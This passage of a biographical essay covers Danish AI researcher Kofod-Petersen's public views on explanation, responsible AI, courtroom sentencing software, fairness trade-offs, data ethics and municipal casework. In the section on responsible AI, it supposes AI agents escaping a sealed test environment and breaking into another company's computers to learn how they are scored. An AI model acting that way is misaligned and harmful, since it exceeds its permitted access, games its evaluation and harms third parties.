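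VisionCheck has an easier task, since it only has to identify who needs a proper examination. EyeSmart's *Smartphone Refractive Screening Goes 2.0 and It's Coming for Kids Too* (2026) reports a test with an eye clinic in Aarhus in which the app classified 16 of 18 children correctly, or 89%. With so few children, the true rate could plausibly be from about 67% to 97%. The report doesn't specify whether the two mistakes were false alarms or missed cases of poor sight.

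In a larger set of records from opticians, the app was right for 85% of children under 15. That figure covers only the "conclusive" cases, which apparently excludes those where the app couldn't give a clear result.

The company suggests that children are especially suitable for the test because their pupils are larger, by a median of 0.69 millimetres, so the camera can capture more. But neither result for children is higher than the accuracy of about 90% in its earlier studies. As of April 2026, the app was optimised only for the iPhone 15 Pro and 16 Pro series. These phones are expensive for the poor communities the company hopes to serve, though one could be enough to screen a whole school.

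## Public statements on AI, 2012 to 2026

Kofod-Petersen has also talked about AI to people outside the field. NTNU lists two lectures he gave for a general audience in 2012, one on intelligent robots in everyday life and one on intelligent traffic lights. That year he also helped present Co-Living, the system that suggested social activities to older people, at a public science event in Trondheim. In 2013 he and Jarl Reitan wrote an article in *Dagens Medisin*, a Norwegian health newspaper, about an app for pensioners "as treatment".

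In 2015 the Norwegian public broadcaster NRK published his opinion piece "Roboter kan ikke alt" ("Robots cannot do everything"). It sounds like a reply to exaggerated claims about robots, but NTNU's list gives only the title. In 2016 he gave a lecture on machine learning and innovation at BoosterConf, a software conference, and another on the past, present and future of AI at a public debate. NTNU lists no later talks, but he probably spoke at a 2017 conference, since NordForsk put his biography on the conference website.

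His actual opinions come from three later sources: a report from 2018, the podcast interview from 2020 and a set of slides from 2024.

### Schooling and explanation, 2018

Microsoft's *Kunstig intelligens i Danmark* (2018) draws on interviews with 23 Danish politicians, experts and opinion formers about the potential of AI and the barriers to it. Kofod-Petersen was one of them, and the report quotes him twice.

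He said the most important thing was to have skilled people, and not only in technical subjects. Developing those skills would take a long time, because it started with what children learn in their first year at school. He said the education system had of course not adapted to a new kind of learning. When Microsoft asked the interviewees what concerned them, the most common answer, from 57%, was that Denmark would not educate and retrain people in time.

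The other quotation is about explanation, which he had worked on with Cassens. He said that a system must be able to "rationalise" its own behaviour, and that transparency and information are the key. The word is a little unfortunate, since people who rationalise often invent a respectable reason afterwards. CREEK, the program from his doctoral research, showed users the links it had actually followed, but a program can also give a plausible reason that played no part in its decision, and the user may not be able to tell. By 2024 he had made the requirement less absolute, and his slides from that year list "do we need rationalisation?" as a question to ask about each problem.

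### Whether AI can be responsible

In the 2020 interview, when asked to define responsible AI, Kofod-Petersen replied that it doesn't exist. He said AI is amoral and "doesn't know anything", so people can only debate whether its use is responsible. He thought some decisions were better left to a human and others to a machine, and that the same ethical requirements should apply to both. He also thought the debate tended to assume that humans were the gold standard.

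A car isn't responsible either, but some cars are safer than others with the same driver, and "responsible AI" often refers to that kind of difference. Kofod-Petersen had co-written the 2013 paper which argued that designers build values into a device whatever the user intends. That argument is compatible with his statement about use only if "use" includes designing the system. He probably meant to include design, since he also talked about building AI responsibly.

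He then called biased systems a mirror. His example was an American system that predicted how many years in prison somebody should get. It had learned from "thousands and thousands of verdicts", so if its answers were unethical, that was because the courts' decisions had been unethical. Blaming the program gives people an excuse not to discuss the courts.

He didn't name the system, but the best-known American debate of this kind was about COMPAS, which works differently. It predicts whether a defendant will reoffend and does not set a sentence. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled that judges could consider the score but could not use it to determine whether somebody went to prison or for how long.

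This affects the argument because a program that copies verdicts would reproduce the habits of judges, while one that predicts reoffending relies on crime records, which reflect where the police look as well as who breaks the law. The second kind of program may still be a mirror, but of a different part of the justice system, and better sentencing alone would not correct it.

Kofod-Petersen also said, more broadly, that he could not think of a single example of unethical AI that wasn't just an automation of what people were already doing. That may have been true of the systems he knew, but it need not be true of AI in general. For example, AI agents that a developer is testing on a sealed-off computer system could, without being told to, break out and get into another company's computers to find out how the test is scored.

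People cheat on tests and break into computers, so the individual acts are familiar. But the developer would not have automated a job its staff did by hand. In the prison example, you can at least look for the fault in the courts, whereas here there would be no existing human practice to correct.

The best reply on his behalf returns to his first step. If the agents are amoral, the people who run the test are responsible for containing them, and calling the agents unethical would only distract from that. This seems right, but it doesn't make the broader claim hold as a general rule, because developers would still have to watch for behaviour nobody asked for, as well as for old prejudices in their data. In 2020 Kofod-Petersen was speaking mostly about programs that score and sort people, but even then he said companies were probably underestimating the unforeseen consequences of what they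 built.

### AI in the courtroom

Kofod-Petersen concluded that AI should be used in courtrooms. He argued that if people don't like how a program sentences defendants, they can take it apart, "fiddle around in the engine room" and put it back together until they are happy with the result, which they can't do with judges. He thought that in many cases, using software was the only responsible thing to do.

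COMPAS is a commercial product, and the defendant in the Wisconsin case complained that he could not examine how it worked because the company treated its method as a trade secret. A court could solve that problem by refusing to buy software whose method is secret.

Today's large models raise a harder problem, because even their developers struggle to explain them. They store what they have learned in billions of numbers, hardly any of which correspond to a rule that a court could read or change. Inspecting the program therefore doesn't reveal why it gave a defendant a particular answer.

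Kofod-Petersen has a good answer to this. A court doesn't need a large model, and he said himself that the software "could be just statistics". A formula that adds up points for age and previous convictions can fit on a sheet of paper. Even with an opaque program, a court can submit the same case twice, change only the defendant's ethnicity and compare the answers. It can't run this test on a judge, who would remember the first hearing.

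"Until we are happy with the result" is the more difficult part, because people may want things that no program can deliver together. Suppose a program labels some defendants as high risk, and that one group of defendants reoffends more often than another:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 100 | 100 |
| Defendants who reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Defendants labelled high risk | 50 | 20 |
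| High-risk defendants who do reoffend | 35 | 14 |
| High-risk defendants who don't | 15 | 6 |

In one sense the program treats the groups equally. In both, a high-risk label is correct 70% of the time, and the program gives that label to 70% of the people who will reoffend. But among people who will not reoffend, it wrongly labels 15 of 50 in group A (30%) and 6 of 80 in group B (7.5%) as high-risk, so those in group A are four times as likely to be mislabeled.

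The court could use a stricter threshold for group A, but then the program would identify fewer of that group's reoffenders. As long as the groups reoffend at different rates and the predictions are imperfect, the three measures cannot all be equal across the groups. Somebody has to decide which kind of fairness matters most, because changing the software won't settle that.

This is arguably a point in his favour. Judges face the same conflict, but nobody can see their error rates, so their choice stays hidden. A court using software would have to make that choice openly. The argument therefore supports using simple, public programs that outsiders can test, but it is a much weaker case for AI in courtrooms generally.

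### Customers, regulation and paying with data

When the interviewer asked why a company would bother to design ethically, Kofod-Petersen said that there was currently no sustainable business model for doing things properly, "only a sustainable business model for doing things improperly". He saw some room for regulation but thought it was far too difficult and, in effect, an admission of defeat. He preferred to rely on consumer demand. Consumers were becoming more concerned about data ethics, he said, so a company that treated their data sensibly might gain a commercial edge, particularly in the EU.

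He thought this was happening slowly because people believed digital services were free and did not realise they were giving their data in exchange. He wanted them to learn that data is a currency, and suggested they work out what they were worth by dividing the value of Facebook by its number of users.

At the end of 2019 Facebook was worth roughly $585 billion and had about 2.5 billion monthly users, or about $235 per user. But that is what investors would pay for all the profits they expect in future, not the price of using the service for a year. Facebook's revenue in 2019 was about $28 per user, which also paid for running the service. Neither figure measures how much a person loses by giving up their data, which a customer would need to know to judge whether it's a good deal.

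A more serious objection is that the people affected by an AI system are often not its customers. A defendant can't choose a court with better software, and someone who applies to the municipality for home care can't go to a competitor instead. Consumer pressure can therefore do little in the settings where Kofod-Petersen most wanted to use AI. Even ordinary customers can rarely see what a company does with their data, so a dishonest firm can advertise good data ethics as easily as an honest one.

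Public bodies could instead use their own buying power, which is probably the best version of his argument. But they would need to know what they were buying, and he thought buyers generally did not. "It's smoke and mirrors you're buying," he said. He recommended the scientific method, meaning that a buyer or developer should ask what the system is for, what it needs, and whether its results and robustness can be properly tested. Testing also has to continue after launch, because conditions can change after a model's training data is collected. For example, a model trained before a price rise to predict which customers will leave may be wrong after it.

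He also wanted to separate the debate about AI from the debate about what he called "monster companies". He said that letting a few firms monopolise the digital world was bad policy, and that people mistook it for a fault in the technology. The distinction is useful, but his own preference for relying on customer demand makes it difficult to maintain, because customers can only reward a more ethical company if they have more than one to choose from.

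### People as poor decision-makers, 2024

In February 2024 Kofod-Petersen spoke at a meeting of LOF, a Danish adult education association. *Kunstig intelligens*, his slides for the talk, introduces AI as a toolbox (Kofod-Petersen, 2024). To find problems that suit AI, he suggested looking for things that people are bad at.

Kofod-Petersen said that humans are very poor at estimating risk and tend to confuse it with what they want. He described them as biased, able to keep track of only about seven things at once, and unable to put their tacit knowledge into words easily. In his view, they are extremely good at constructing patterns but not especially good at recognising real ones. He said good decisions should be consistent, traceable, transparent, reproducible and open to testing. He contrasted artificial intelligence with "augmented intelligence", in which the machine supports a person's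 judgement.

One of Kofod-Petersen's two examples was road haulage, where he wrote that about 50% of all lorries drive around empty and profit margins run from −4% to 2%. The 50% figure looks much too high. According to Eurostat, goods vehicles in the EU run empty for about a fifth of the kilometres they drive. Half would mean that almost every lorry returned empty. He also wrote that road vehicles cause 72% of the EU's transport emissions, which is about right, but most of that comes from passenger cars, not lorries.

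Route planning is nevertheless a good example of something people do badly. A driver can make 10 deliveries in about 3.6 million orders, and 15 deliveries in 1.3 trillion. The slides list nine standard versions of the problem, such as routes with fixed delivery times, several depots or limited space in each lorry. Software can search the possible routes far better than a dispatcher can. But some lorries are empty because one region sends out more goods than it receives, or because a milk tanker can't carry furniture on the way back. Others are empty because competing firms don't share their loads, which would be an example of what Kofod-Petersen had argued in 2020, that AI projects are really organisational projects.

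His other example was casework in Danish municipalities. Citizens can appeal many municipal decisions to the National Social Appeals Board (Ankestyrelsen). According to the slides, about 24% of the cases that reach the board contain formal errors, and the board changes about 30%, or 5,554 cases. The written reasons typically fall short of what administrative law requires.

Those numbers imply about 18,500 appeals. They don't show that municipalities get 30% of their decisions wrong, because people are more likely to appeal a decision that looks wrong. The board's count of changed cases also includes those it sends back for a new decision, some of which may end with the same result. Kofod-Petersen added that there were presumably many errors nobody recorded. That is likely, since not everyone with a good case appeals. Unrecorded errors would raise the total, but the share of all decisions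 that are wrong could still be well below 30%.

He proposed case-based reasoning for this work, so that a caseworker could start from a similar earlier case. The method suits an office that is supposed to treat like cases alike, and it gives the caseworker a specific case to point to. However, his own argument about mirrors applies here. If municipalities make as many mistakes as he says, a store of their past decisions will contain many of them. The system would need to prioritize cases that the appeals board had checked, and caseworkers would have to test each suggestion before accepting it.

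### Swapping "AI-systems" for "humans"

One slide in the talk quotes an EU text about AI systems, almost certainly from the European Commission's 2020 white paper on AI. The white paper was a forerunner of the AI Act, the EU law that sets duties according to the risk of each use of AI. The quoted text warns that many AI systems are opaque, complex, unpredictable and partly autonomous. Authorities and affected people may therefore be unable to check how a decision was made or whether it followed the rules, and people may find it hard to get justice.

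The next slide repeats the passage with "humans" in place of "AI-systems". The passage still makes sense, because nobody can look inside a caseworker's head and people do behave unpredictably. The conclusion, on a third slide, is that the same ethics apply to humans and machines.

The comparison leaves out differences in accountability and scale. A caseworker can be questioned, disciplined or taken to court, and the legal system has had centuries to develop ways of doing this. The Commission worried that AI would make the existing rules harder to enforce. A faulty program can also affect far more people than one prejudiced caseworker, because it can treat everyone in the country the same wrong way.

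Kofod-Petersen could answer that scale can help as well as harm, since correcting the program helps everyone at once, whereas retraining a thousand caseworkers is slow and uncertain. He could also say that a person's explanation may be no more accurate than a machine's. The substitution shows that opacity alone is a poor reason to prefer humans, but not that the same safeguards will work for humans and machines, which could need different rules even under the same ethics.

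In the slides, he presented the AI Act's risk-based approach without rejecting regulation, and reminded the audience that the Act doesn't exempt anyone from other laws. He also mentioned the ethics of *not* using AI, which recalls his earlier view that software is sometimes the only responsible choice. Since he was speaking to adult educators, he ended by discussing the public's understanding of AI. He thought it essential for "Mr and Mrs Jensen", the Danish equivalent of the average couple, to have an informed view of AI, and wanted AI taught both in schools and in general education.

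### Hype and catastrophic risk

Kofod-Petersen has said little about hype directly. The closest examples are his "smoke and mirrors" remark and the title of the NRK piece. Microsoft's report has a passage headed "Turn down the hype", but that passage quotes other people. In 2020 he was quite positive about what language technology could do, saying that modern methods would generally beat humans on standard tests as long as the task did not involve "too much proper understanding". That qualification was reasonable at the time, but is much less so now that AI systems prove major mathematical conjectures.

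He has made no known statement on catastrophic risk, the possibility that advanced AI could escape human control or cause deaths on a huge scale. The 2020 interviewer didn't ask about it, and it was not among the seven concerns that Microsoft's interviewees could choose from. It does not appear in the 2024 slides. His description of AI as amoral doesn't show whether he is worried about it, because someone with that view could be either relaxed or alarmed about what an amoral system might do.

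The LOF talk is his latest known statement on AI in general. The press quoted him in 2026 about OptikosPrime's eye test, but not about these wider questions. He may well have discussed them elsewhere, so his opinion of catastrophic risk is unknown.
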